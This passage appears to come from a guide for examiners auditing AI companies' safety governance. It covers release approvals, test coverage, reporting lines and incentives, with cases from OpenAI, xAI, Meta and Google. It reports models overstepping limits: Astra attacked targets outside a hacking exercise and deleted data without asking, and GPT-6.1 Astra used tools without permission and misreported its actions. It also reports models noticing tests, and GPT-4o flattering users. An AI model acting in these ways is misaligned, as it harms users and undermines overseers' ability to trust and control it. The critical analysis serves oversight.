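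Two other insiders appear to support Murati, but both of their accounts may originate with her. In a 52-page memo to the independent directors, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, accused Altman of lying to her about the review. In his own deposition in October 2025, however, Sutskever said that his screenshots on the matter came from Murati, that he had not asked Kwon about it, and that he did not know whether the model had gone through the board. He added that the experience had taught him the importance of first-hand knowledge. Tasha McCauley, a director who received the memo, also testified that Altman had been dishonest about the model, according to a Business Insider article that Sarkari Forms reposted. An examiner would next question Kwon and look for any messages between him and Altman.

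OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reports that Altman said "I believe so" when Molo asked if he was trustworthy, and conceded that there had probably been times in his life when he had not told the truth. His lawyers later filed a written objection to these questions, Tech Brew reported. The jury found for OpenAI, and the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The verdict does not settle what Altman told Murati, because Musk's claims were about OpenAI's charitable mission.

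Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* quotes Murati's complaint that Altman said different things to different people and created chaos. She did not describe the episode as a safety scandal, and she backed his return after the directors fired him. But this kind of chaos is a safety problem when it concerns who must review a model. Even on the account most favourable to Altman, two senior executives came away with different answers to whether a model needed review, and the matter was settled because one of them happened to check.

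GPT-4 Turbo was also a borderline case, since a company can be unsure in good faith whether a cheaper version of an approved model counts as a new one. A good rule defines what triggers a review, names the person who decides doubtful cases, and requires that decision in writing. That person should not be someone who wants the launch to go ahead. Without such a rule, Murati's approach of sending the model to review when in doubt is the sensible default.

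### Grok's instructions

Requiring approval for models is of little use if staff can change a model's behaviour without it. Developers guide a chatbot's answers with a set of standing instructions called a system prompt. Staff can edit these instructions in minutes without retraining the model, and the edit can change what millions of people see. Safety frameworks mostly cover new models, so they may not require approval for such an edit.

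xAI, Musk's AI company, had to explain its chatbot Grok three times in 2025. In February, users found that Grok's instructions told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, replied that an employee who had come from OpenAI had made the change without asking anyone, and that the company had reversed it.

In May, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, bypassing the company's review process. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, to add checks so that employees could not change them without review, and to set up a team to monitor answers around the clock.

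In July, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI apologised and blamed an update to code that fed instructions to the bot. The update was live for 16 hours. It brought back old instructions, including one telling Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, and made Grok echo users' extremist posts. xAI removed the code.

When the company called the change "unauthorised" in May, it blamed one person, but it also conceded something worrying, which is that one person could change the product in the middle of the night. If an employee could skip the review process, it was closer to a custom than an enforced control. The company should have learned this from the February episode, which also involved an edit that nobody else approved.

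xAI described the July failure differently, as a faulty update rather than a rogue edit. It explained the technical fault but did not name who had approved the update. Either reviewers looked at the change and missed the problem, or the new checks covered the prompt but not the code around it. The first would call for better tests, and the second for a wider definition of what needs review.

An examiner can tell these apart with records that any software company keeps. The change log shows who made an edit, when, and who approved it. The list of access rights shows how many people could have made that edit alone. It's also worth asking for every emergency change in the past six months, because staff under pressure will be tempted to use the fast route for ordinary fixes. Companies need such a route for urgent fixes, and it is reasonable if somebody reviews each change the next day.

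### When everyone signed

Meta's chatbot rules are the hardest case for the approval trace, because the company would have passed it easily. In August 2025, Reuters published parts of *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, an internal document of more than 200 pages that set out what behaviour staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's chatbots. The document allowed chatbots "to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and to help users argue that black people are less intelligent than white people. According to Reuters, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the standards, as had its chief ethicist.

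Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages on romantic role-play with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the examples in question were erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies, and that Meta had removed them. He also acknowledged the company had enforced its rules inconsistently.

People from several departments had signed off on the rules, including one whose job was ethics. None of the signs described so far would have revealed the problem, and it was journalists who stopped the rules.

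One explanation is that each department checked only its own part. A lawyer can check whether a rule is legal, and an engineer whether the company can apply it consistently, and both can sign in good faith without asking whether a decent company should have such a rule. Some signatories may also never have read the passage about children, since the document was 200 pages long. If either is true, an owner would have added something that the signatures did not. An owner has a reason to read the worst pages first, because they have to answer for the whole result, including the parts that no department covers.

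But the signatories may have read the passage and thought it acceptable, perhaps because strict rules made the chatbots dull. A single owner with the same view would have approved it too. Clear ownership makes it easier to find out who was wrong, and it may make people more careful, but it doesn't guarantee good judgement. Reuters' reporting does not establish which explanation is right.

When a company's approvals look complete, the examiner should also show the most alarming passage in the document to each person who signed it and ask what they understood their signature to mean. "I was only checking the privacy section" and "I thought it was fine" are both bad answers, but they call for different remedies. Stone described the examples as erroneous, which makes the question more pressing, because an error that gets past several departments and an ethicist suggests that the document still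 contains similar ones.

### Where safety staff report

Whoever decides whether to release a system relies on what safety staff find, and those findings depend partly on whom the staff report to. A developer can put safety staff inside its research division or have them report separately to top leadership.

Researchers know what a model is like months before anyone else does. Safety staff who work among them can influence how they train it, hear about odd results informally, and get the right checkpoint without filing a request. A separate team tends to get involved later, when changing the model is expensive and the launch date is set. But safety staff who report to the head of research must raise their objections with someone who wants the model to succeed, whose own work they are objecting to, and who may decide their pay.

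OpenAI merged its safety and research teams in July 2026, as Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, was leaving. Mia Glaese took charge of the merged teams with the new title of vice president of research and safety, and Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. This was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*.

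Mark Chen, the chief research officer, gave staff the company's reasons in a memo quoted by The Next Web. He wrote that safety work should be part of developing frontier models, so that it could influence major decisions about models, products and launches sooner and more directly. According to Gizmodo, he also told Wired that OpenAI was training models much faster and that release cycles were much shorter, which made safety work harder than ever to coordinate.

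Critics replied that a safety team inside research has less independence and less leverage to delay or block a product. The newsletter aidatumpoint, in *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, noted that Glaese reports to Chen, so safety staff now answer to the executive responsible for the research. It also objected to Chen's reasoning, arguing that if faster releases were making safety harder, OpenAI could have slowed them down instead of changing its organisation chart.

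That last objection is the strongest because it concerns what the company did with its own diagnosis. Chen may still be right that the merger helps, because a separate team that learns about a model a week before launch has little besides its independence. Gizmodo also cautions that there is no direct evidence that OpenAI made the change to cut safety procedures and launch faster. The many earlier departures of its safety leaders aren't direct evidence of this either.

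The reporting line alone does not decide whether OpenAI's safety staff can stop a release, so an examiner should also check three things. The first is whether Jain, or whoever takes the job permanently, can go to the chief executive or the board's safety committee without Glaese's and Chen's permission. The second is who sets the safety leaders' pay and whether any of it depends on launches. The third is how often safety staff delayed a release in the year before the merger, compared with the year after. If Chen is right, safety staff should be asking for changes earlier and getting more of them, and a fall in late delays would then be good news. If both early changes and late delays become rarer, the critics were probably right.

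### What the EU Code of Practice asks for

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a partial answer to this dilemma. Companies can use the voluntary Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter is for developers of the most capable models, which could pose "systemic risks" to the public. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the Code. xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused to sign any of it.

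Signatories promise to define who is responsible for systemic risk at every level of the company, and the Code separates four jobs:

- **Oversight** means supervising how the company handles risk. A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body, can do this.
- **Ownership** means managing the risks themselves and responding to serious incidents. It belongs to the executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as research and product development, and they can pass parts of it down to named managers.
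- **Support and monitoring** means helping the owners, checking on them, and conducting risk assessments. At least one senior executive should have this job, such as a chief risk officer.
- **Assurance** means telling the board, or a similar body, whether all of this is adequate. An internal audit team would normally provide it, with outside help where appropriate.

Regulators will presume that a company has met this commitment if it divides the jobs in roughly this way. One condition, directly relevant to OpenAI's merger, is that the executive in charge of support and monitoring must not also be responsible for research, product development or other core business that could produce the risk. Under the Code, research leaders should be responsible for the risks of what they build, which is close to Chen's argument, and somebody outside research should check on them, which is what his critics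 want.

A vice president of research and safety could not easily be that second person. OpenAI may have given the job to another executive, and the Code lets companies meet the commitment in other ways, so the merger alone is not a breach. An examiner should ask OpenAI who holds the role.

The Code's second measure requires the company's leadership to ensure that the people with these responsibilities have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power is easy to overlook, but testers need a lot of it and compete for it with the teams that train the next model. A safety lead who has to ask the head of research for machine time may not get enough to run the tests that could justify stopping a release.

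Under the Code's third measure, signatories agree to promote a healthy risk culture. The Code's indicators of such a culture include leaders who explain the safety framework to staff, room to challenge decisions, and risk assessors who are independent enough to reach unbiased conclusions. They also include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and internal reporting channels that people use and managers act on.

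An examiner can ask for the survey questions and the results by team, since a good average may hide one frightened team. The reporting channel should have a log. If the log is empty at a company with thousands of employees and several launches a year, staff are more likely to distrust the channel than to have nothing to report.

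## Checking whether the safety tests were finished before release

A person with the power to stop a release can use that power well only if they have the test results when they decide. Companies tend to report only that the team "completed its evaluations". A test can fall short in four ways, and an examiner has to check for each separately because each shows up in a different record.

### Four ways a test can fall short

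Staff may never have run a planned test. To find out, an examiner needs the earliest version of the test plan, from before anyone set the launch date, as well as the later ones. Otherwise the examiner could miss deleted tests, because a team that plans twelve tests and deletes three a week before launch can truthfully report that it finished the whole plan.

Staff may have run the test on an earlier checkpoint than the one released. Developers often keep training a model while testers work on it, and the extra training can change behaviour that the testers have already approved. An engineer can check for this with a hash, a short code computed from the model file that changes if even one of the model's numbers does. If the hash in the test log matches the hash of the file that customers use, the testers had the right model. Outsiders rarely see hashes, but they can look for phrases like "near-final"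 in the system card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the version that Apollo Research tested as "near-final, representative". That version may have been representative, but an examiner should ask what training came afterwards.

The test may have had too little time. Comparing its start and end timestamps with the planned duration shows whether it did. The end time also needs to be compared with the time of approval, because a result that arrived after approval can't have informed the decision, and the test should then be counted as not run for that decision.

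Finally, leaders may have seen a bad result and released the system anyway. The examiner can find this in the minutes of the release decision. Overruling a result is sometimes correct, since tests can raise false alarms, but good minutes record who overruled it and why. If the minutes record only that "the committee discussed the results", the examiner should ask the tester who produced the bad result what happened to it.

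### When nine of twelve means four

In this invented example, a company's staff plan twelve tests for a model in April, and the company releases it on 20 June. The briefing for the executive who approves the release reads "nine of twelve done, no blocking issues".

| Condition | Tests that still count | Record to check |
|---|---|---|
| In the April plan | 12 | First version of the test plan |
| Finished before the approval | 9 | Timestamps on the results and the approval |
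| Also run on the released checkpoint | 6 | Version identifiers |
| Also run for the planned time | 4 | Start and end times |

The briefing implies 75% coverage, but true coverage is four out of twelve, or 33%. Nobody lied to the executive, who heard "nine done" and naturally assumed that all nine tests had been run on this model and at full length.

Four is a strict count, and the company could fairly object to it. A test on a checkpoint saved two days before the final one is still informative, and a test that got nine of its ten planned days is nearly complete. The examiner should therefore report all four numbers and say which tests dropped out, which often matters more than how many did. When time is short, slow tests, such as several weeks of attacks by hired experts, are the first to be cut back, and those are often the tests that find problems nobody had thought of. If the eight missing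 tests include all the slow ones, even 33% overstates how much of the planned testing was done.

A sound test counts towards coverage even if its result was overruled. If one of the four sound tests found a serious fault and the executive shipped the model anyway, coverage is still four. The examiner should report the decision to ship as a separate problem.

An outsider can try a rough version of this calculation using the system card, if the company published one. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, as TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) noted.

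### From months to days

The best-known complaint about testing time concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. Members of its safety team told the Washington Post they felt pressured to rush the tests meant to prevent catastrophic harm so that the company could keep its launch date. The testing took one week, according to Futurism's account of the Post's report. One anonymous source said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe, and added, "We basically failed at the process."

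OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though she acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. An anonymous member of the preparedness team, which tests for the most severe dangers, said the team had enough time because it had done dry runs beforehand. But the team member admitted that the testing was squeezed and that the team had said afterwards, "Let's not do it again."

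The people giving these accounts may agree that the tests ran quickly and disagree only about whether a week was enough. Dry runs help because staff can fix broken software and practise the procedure before the real model arrives. But a dry run uses an earlier version, so it can't replace time with the model that customers will get. The test plan would settle most of this disagreement. If it allowed three weeks for testing, and this fell to one when the launch date was set, the team lost two weeks to the schedule.

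In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days for evaluations that had previously taken months. Testers had six months for GPT-4, and one of them recalled that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. The newspaper also reported that testers often worked on earlier versions than the ones OpenAI released. OpenAI responded that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation.

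Both reports relied on anonymous insiders, and they are now dated because OpenAI has since rewritten its safety framework and changed the head of its safety systems. The few firm figures for 2026 concern outside evaluators. METR had ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1, as described earlier. Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra, including only two with high-volume access to a version whose written reasoning it could read. Three days is very little time to test what OpenAI called the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed.

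It is less clear how long OpenAI's own staff had for testing, but they took extra time on one danger. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking abilities and that it would expand its testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It released the model on 3 September, nearly four weeks later. So "days instead of months" no longer describes all of OpenAI's testing, although it was still about right for one outside evaluator.

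### Do automated tests excuse a short schedule?

The best defence of shorter testing is that much of it is now automated. A company can do more testing in a week in 2026 than it did in six months in 2023, so an examiner who only counts days will accuse efficient companies of carelessness.

For finding rare misbehaviour, automated testing is better than reading tasks by hand, as well as faster. The Astra system card gives an example. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own employees, replayed the last step of each with Astra and with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and had another model flag misbehaviour. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without asking, or about six per 10,000 tasks. Sol received 73. Staff who read 300 of Astra's tasks by hand would most likely have found no serious misbehaviour and might have concluded that the problem didn't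 exist.

Apollo's three days of testing show the limits of this argument. In one test, Astra worked on a simulated research task, and Apollo had plenty of data from 10,000 ordinary runs and another 20,000 for comparison. But in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning Apollo allowed, Astra's reasoning included a remark that it was probably being tested. A model that notices a test may behave better than it would with a real user. Apollo concluded that, because of this awareness and the short testing period, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model either way. Faster computers would have done little to help, because Apollo's staff needed more time to read, think and design new tests.

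The UK AI Security Institute was also still investigating one of its test results when OpenAI published the card. It had given Astra hard hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly. The Institute did not know whether Astra attacked only when it realised that the targets were fake, and was running experiments to find out. A chart of completed tests would still have shown this test as done. An examiner should ask OpenAI which results from those experiments would have changed its decision, and why it didn't need to wait for them.

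Automated tests can also go wrong without anyone noticing, because a misconfigured test produces a score that looks like any other. On 22 September, 19 days after the launch, OpenAI corrected Astra's published results on a set of health questions because the test had been misconfigured. To its credit, OpenAI disclosed the error, which was not in a test for catastrophic dangers. Still, somebody has to check automated tests, and a tight schedule may not leave enough time to do so.

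When a safety test takes less time than it used to, an examiner can check which part of the work got shorter. Faster computing is harmless, but automation was supposed to give people more time to read strange transcripts, investigate them and test again after a fix, so it is a loss if they have less. An examiner can also ask whether staff ever ran the new automated test and the old slow one on the same model and compared the results. The coverage calculation treats honest automation fairly because it uses the planned time. A company that has really cut a test from ten days to two will have changed the plan, in writing and with a reason, before it knew the launch date.

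### The update that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. It endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put the number of people using ChatGPT each week at about 500 million. The company's longer post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is unusually frank about the decision to launch.

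The trouble started in training, when OpenAI combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Training pushes a model towards whatever earns rewards, and users tend to rate agreement highly. In its early assessment, OpenAI said the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

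The update then went through review. It generally did well on automated tests of areas such as maths, coding and personality. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of everyone else. These users seemed to like it. Experienced staff then talked to the model, which the company informally calls a "vibe check", and some of them said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

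No test in OpenAI's release process measured sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance, and the Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. But none of this had led to a test that models had to pass before launch. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users.

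OpenAI therefore had good numbers, but the testers were uneasy. It launched because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The post-mortem attributes the decision to "we" throughout, so a reader can't tell who made it or whether anyone argued against it.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

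Two of the four failures occurred here. The missing test was the worse one, because OpenAI's own rules named the fault and its own staff had discussed it. Releasing the model despite the testers' unease is easier to excuse. Their unease was vague, and a company that cancelled every launch because a few experts felt uncomfortable might never launch anything. OpenAI also wrote its account knowing the outcome, which probably makes the testers' early remarks look more pointed than they did at the time. An examiner would want the testers' notes from before 24 April, and would ask how often testers had said a model felt off when nothing was wrong.

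The user data was also especially poor evidence about sycophancy. People like flattery, so a flattering model will do well in a test of what users prefer. The A/B test's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that had helped make the model sycophantic. An examiner should check whether a company is judging a model by the measure it trained the model to improve.

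The coverage calculation would have missed all of this. If OpenAI ran every test in its plan, on the right version and for the full time, it would have scored 100% even though the plan was incomplete. An examiner should therefore compare the plan with the company's other documents before calculating coverage. These include its rules for model behaviour, its research on risks and the complaints it received about the last release. If a risk appears in those documents but has no test in the plan, the omission needs an explanation.

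OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and explain even small updates to the public. Most importantly, it said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a matter of judgement and the A/B results looked good. Until then, it had used its deception tests more to track progress than to stop releases.

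### The Astra launch that OpenAI stopped

Seventeen months later, OpenAI did stop a release over deception. On 28 September 2026, it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

This came after the August delay to the original Astra. According to OpenAI's account of the preparations, the company also paused some internal work during that delay and held back a large training run, which it restarted on 28 August once new security requirements were in place. Two days before the launch, Forlini reported that OpenAI planned to limit access to the model's advanced hacking features (*OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*, 2026). OpenAI also began to require models of this class to pass an alignment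 evaluation before staff could use them, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports, based on comments by Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One measured whether the model stayed within its assigned task, and the other whether it reported its actions truthfully. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that the model used outside tools and services in ways that went beyond its assignment, without asking permission.

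The cancellation is good evidence that OpenAI had tests a model could fail, and that someone acted on a failure even though a launch was planned. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026) points out that the news came at an awkward time, a day before the company's annual developer conference. The decision also fits the promise OpenAI made after the sycophancy release. An action that requires a sacrifice from a company is better evidence than a policy. Critics who say that OpenAI never lets safety results delay a product now have to explain this case.

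The cancellation is much weaker evidence about how complete OpenAI's testing is. One bad result is enough to stop a launch, so a company could cancel a model after running only four of twelve tests. The other eight matter most for models that pass the first four, because those are the ones that reach users. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that same month, after Apollo's three days of testing.

OpenAI may also have given up less than it appeared to by cancelling the launch. It had released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and two smaller models later in the month, so customers already had something new. Giving up an upgrade is easier than giving up a flagship that a rival is about to overtake. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing for expected stock market listings. A company in that position might gain from looking careful. Nothing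 suggests that OpenAI cancelled the launch for show, but an examiner should give more credit for a cancellation that hurts the company's business.

David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, made his resignation public in the same week. He wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking enough care (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers, and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. Robinson's complaint is compatible with the cancellation, because a company can rush most of its launches and still stop one when the result is bad enough.

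The absence of a pause doesn't show that a company is careless, either. Axios reported that in August, while OpenAI was pausing work, Anthropic maintained that its existing safeguards made a slowdown unnecessary. Anthropic may have been overconfident, or its safeguards may have been better than OpenAI's. A company that never cancels a launch may be fixing its models early, or its tests may be so easy that no model fails them. To find out which, the examiner can ask for the last few times a test result changed anything, even if the change was only a week's delay or another round of training.

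Staff may still have access to a model after the company stops its release to customers. Jain said the company wanted its development to be safe inside the company as well as for users, so it is fair to ask who could still use GPT-6.1 Astra after 28 September, and for what.

According to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026), OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, which was seven weeks after the cancellation. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published the same day, has a page headed "Blocker Deception". Seven weeks may be enough time to fix two faults, but it is also enough to train a model to pass two particular tests. An examiner should ask for the scores of GPT-6, 6.1 and 6.2 on the evaluations that 6.1 failed, and check that the passing mark stayed the same. OpenAI had updated some of its alignment evaluations six days before the cancellation, so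 scores from different system cards may not be comparable. The best evidence of a real fix would be a good result on new tests of the same two faults, written by people who had no part in the training.

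## Finding the pressure behind a release date

Every company with a launch date hurries, which is usually harmless but becomes dangerous when the company would keep the date whatever the safety tests found. Staff can't always tell whether it would, because production pressure can influence people without their noticing. An examiner can work it out from when managers set the date, who had to prove their case when the evidence was unclear, what the company pays and promotes people for, and whether safety teams got the resources that leaders promised.

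### Dates that move and dates that don't

The first document that mentions the launch date is worth finding, because its own date shows whether managers chose the launch date before or after they knew how long testing would take. A careful company may also choose a date early, because companies book conference halls and sign contracts with partners months ahead, and it can still meet that date by leaving out whatever it hasn't finished testing. OpenAI reportedly planned the launch party for GPT-4o before it knew whether the model was safe, which is a worse sign than an early date.

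What gives way when testing overruns is more informative than the date itself, and a list of past delays shows this well. Here is one for an invented company:

| Launch | Planned | Actual | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 February | 24 February | Too few servers |
| B | 6 April | 6 April | No change |
| C | 1 June | 9 June | Fault in the payment page |
| D | 3 August | 3 August | No change, with two safety tests unfinished |
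| E | 5 October | 19 October | Promotional film late |

The company delayed three of its five launches, by 36 days in total, but never for safety. If its managers say that they could not have moved launch D, the examiner can cite the film in reply. The lack of safety delays would be less worrying if the testers had always finished on time and found nothing serious, so the examiner also needs the test records.

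### Who has to prove their case

Test results are often unclear, and somebody then has to decide whether to launch. When OpenAI delayed Astra in August 2026 because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities, it put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to launch. If the burden had been on the people who wanted to delay, the company would have launched because nobody had shown that Astra had those abilities.

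The wording of the launch paper usually shows whether a company requires evidence of safety to release or evidence of danger to delay. "These six tests show that the risk is below our limit" gives a reader something to check, whereas "No blocking issues found" is true even if nobody looked. An examiner can also ask product managers and testers separately what would have happened if a particular test had been inconclusive. If the testers say "we'd have had to make the case for a delay", the burden of proof is on them, whatever the safety framework requires.

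### Google's launch of Bard

Google's release of its chatbot Bard in March 2023 is the best-documented older example of both problems. Most of what outsiders know comes from a Bloomberg investigation, republished in Insurance Journal as *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), which drew on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers.

In December 2022, a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google's leaders declared a "code red". Employees said the leaders believed the public might forgive a new product's faults if the company called it an experiment. That month Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told the group responsible for upholding Google's AI principles that some compromises might be necessary to release products faster. Google scored products' readiness in several categories. Gennai said child safety would still need a score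 of 100%, but 80% or 85% might be enough for "fairness", which meant reducing bias.

In February, the month Google began promoting Bard, an employee wrote in an internal group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people saw the message, and many agreed that Bard's answers were contradictory or plainly wrong. Staff who tried Bard shortly before its release reported that its advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash, and that its advice on scuba diving could kill someone.

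In March, members of Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation that concluded Bard might harm people and wasn't ready. Bloomberg's sources said Gennai overruled it, and the launch followed soon after. Gennai replied that the decision was not hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who chose a limited experimental launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers. Google said that responsible AI remained a top priority and that it was still investing in the teams that worked on it.

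In both accounts, reviewers thought Bard wasn't ready and more senior people launched it anyway. The accounts differ over who decided, and neither makes clear what the senior leaders read. Gennai stated that the list of risks reached them, but not whether the reviewers' conclusion did. A list of risks is a much weaker warning than a conclusion that the product isn't ready. An examiner could find out what the leaders were told in an afternoon, by comparing the reviewers' original evaluation with the version the leaders received.

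The order of events counts against Google whichever account is right. It had announced the product before the risk review was over, so by March a delay would have been publicly embarrassing. It had also started discussing lower thresholds in December, right after a rival's success. Companies can have good reasons to lower a threshold, but none of the reported reasons here involved new evidence about fairness.

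In Google's defence, some employees thought the company had done enough checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. A limited experiment is also a reasonable way to release an uncertain product, if it has a cap on the number of users, a date for reviewing the results, and a result that would end it. If a company can't show that it planned these, it was probably running an experiment in name only.

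### What the company rewards

A former Google employee told Bloomberg that managers routinely discouraged them from working on fairness, saying it got in the way of their "real work", and that this affected their performance review. One person's account proves little about a company that large, but researchers who interviewed staff across the industry heard similar things.

For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations on four continents about what their organisations did about responsible AI, what was beginning to change, and what an ideal organisation would do. The practitioners mostly described reactive work, started in response to bad publicity or other outside pressure. Many did this work on top of their official jobs. The usual measures of a product's success were short-term and gave them little credit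 for preventing harm that might appear years later.

In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed about 25 people whose job was to bring ethics into product development. These workers struggled to get attention in companies organised around launches and to express their work in the metrics that determined rewards. Frequent reorganisations cut them off from colleagues whose trust they had earned. Since the companies' written policies had little connection with daily practice, the workers had to persuade product teams one at a time. Raising a problem was a personal risk, especially for people from marginalised backgrounds.

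For *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) looked beyond ethics staff, surveying 115 software engineers and interviewing 21, across five continents, about concerns the engineers named themselves. These ranged from simple bugs to whether a whole industry should exist, and included military work, surveillance and advertising. Most engineers could easily spot a problem but often lacked the power to fix it, even when they were relatively senior, because of their employers' incentives or their own insecure circumstances. This is a good reason to be sceptical when a company responds to a bad launch with ethics training, since staff may have already noticed the problems they are being trained to spot.

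The three studies have similar findings on incentives despite their different samples, which makes the finding fairly convincing. They can't show how common the problem is, because people who agree to an interview about ethics at work are likely to care about it more than their colleagues do, and probably have more frustrations to report. The researchers also did not compare companies that launched responsibly with ones that didn't. They did the interviews before releases reached today's pace, mostly with people who worried about bias and privacy rather than about models that can hack.

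For a particular company, promotion files are better evidence than any of this. An examiner could read the written case for each of the last ten promotions among people who work on releases, and count how many cite a launch and how many cite a fault found or a delay that turned out to be justified. If all ten cite a launch and none cites a fault or a delay, ambitious staff will have noticed that launches get people promoted. The examiner should also check what bonuses reward, especially those of whoever signs the release. A company can easily abolish a bonus for meeting a specific date, but if it pays staff partly in shares, it's hard to avoid giving everyone, including the safety team, some interest in a successful launch.

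### The promise of 20% of OpenAI's computing power

Resources are the easiest of the four to measure, if the company's promise was clear. In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years". The company dissolved the team, which had about 25 members, in May 2024.

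*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that the team never received anything close to that share, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work. It got a much smaller amount in the company's regular budget, which leaders reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for more between budgets, but senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, an unsigned summary of the *New Yorker* investigation, puts the actual share at 1% to 2%, often on the company's oldest hardware.

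Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on how the 20% was meant to be calculated, and one of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the team. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% in each of the first three years and the remaining 14% to 17% in the fourth. The reported share is far below the first two readings and fits the third exactly. On that reading, nobody could have shown before 2027 that OpenAI was behind.

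No sensible reader in 2023 would have understood the promise that way, and a company that meant to keep it would hardly have refused the team's requests while the team was so far below 20%. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, said when he resigned that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports that he had disagreed for quite some time with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities.

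The cause of the shortage is less certain. Five sources said it became worse after the failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, in which Sutskever took part. Another said the team had been short from the beginning. If the five are right, the team's budget depended on Sutskever's standing with the chief executive, which is also a warning sign. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and described a plan that put more weight on testing models in development than on theories about future ones. That research strategy is defensible, but it differs from the one the company had announced.

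A useful promise of resources specifies the total from which the share is taken, the period it covers, what spending counts towards it, and who will report the figures. An examiner can then ask for a quarterly record of how much machine time the safety teams requested, received and used, and who refused the rest. The record should also include the type of hardware, since an hour on an old chip provides much less computation than an hour on a new one.

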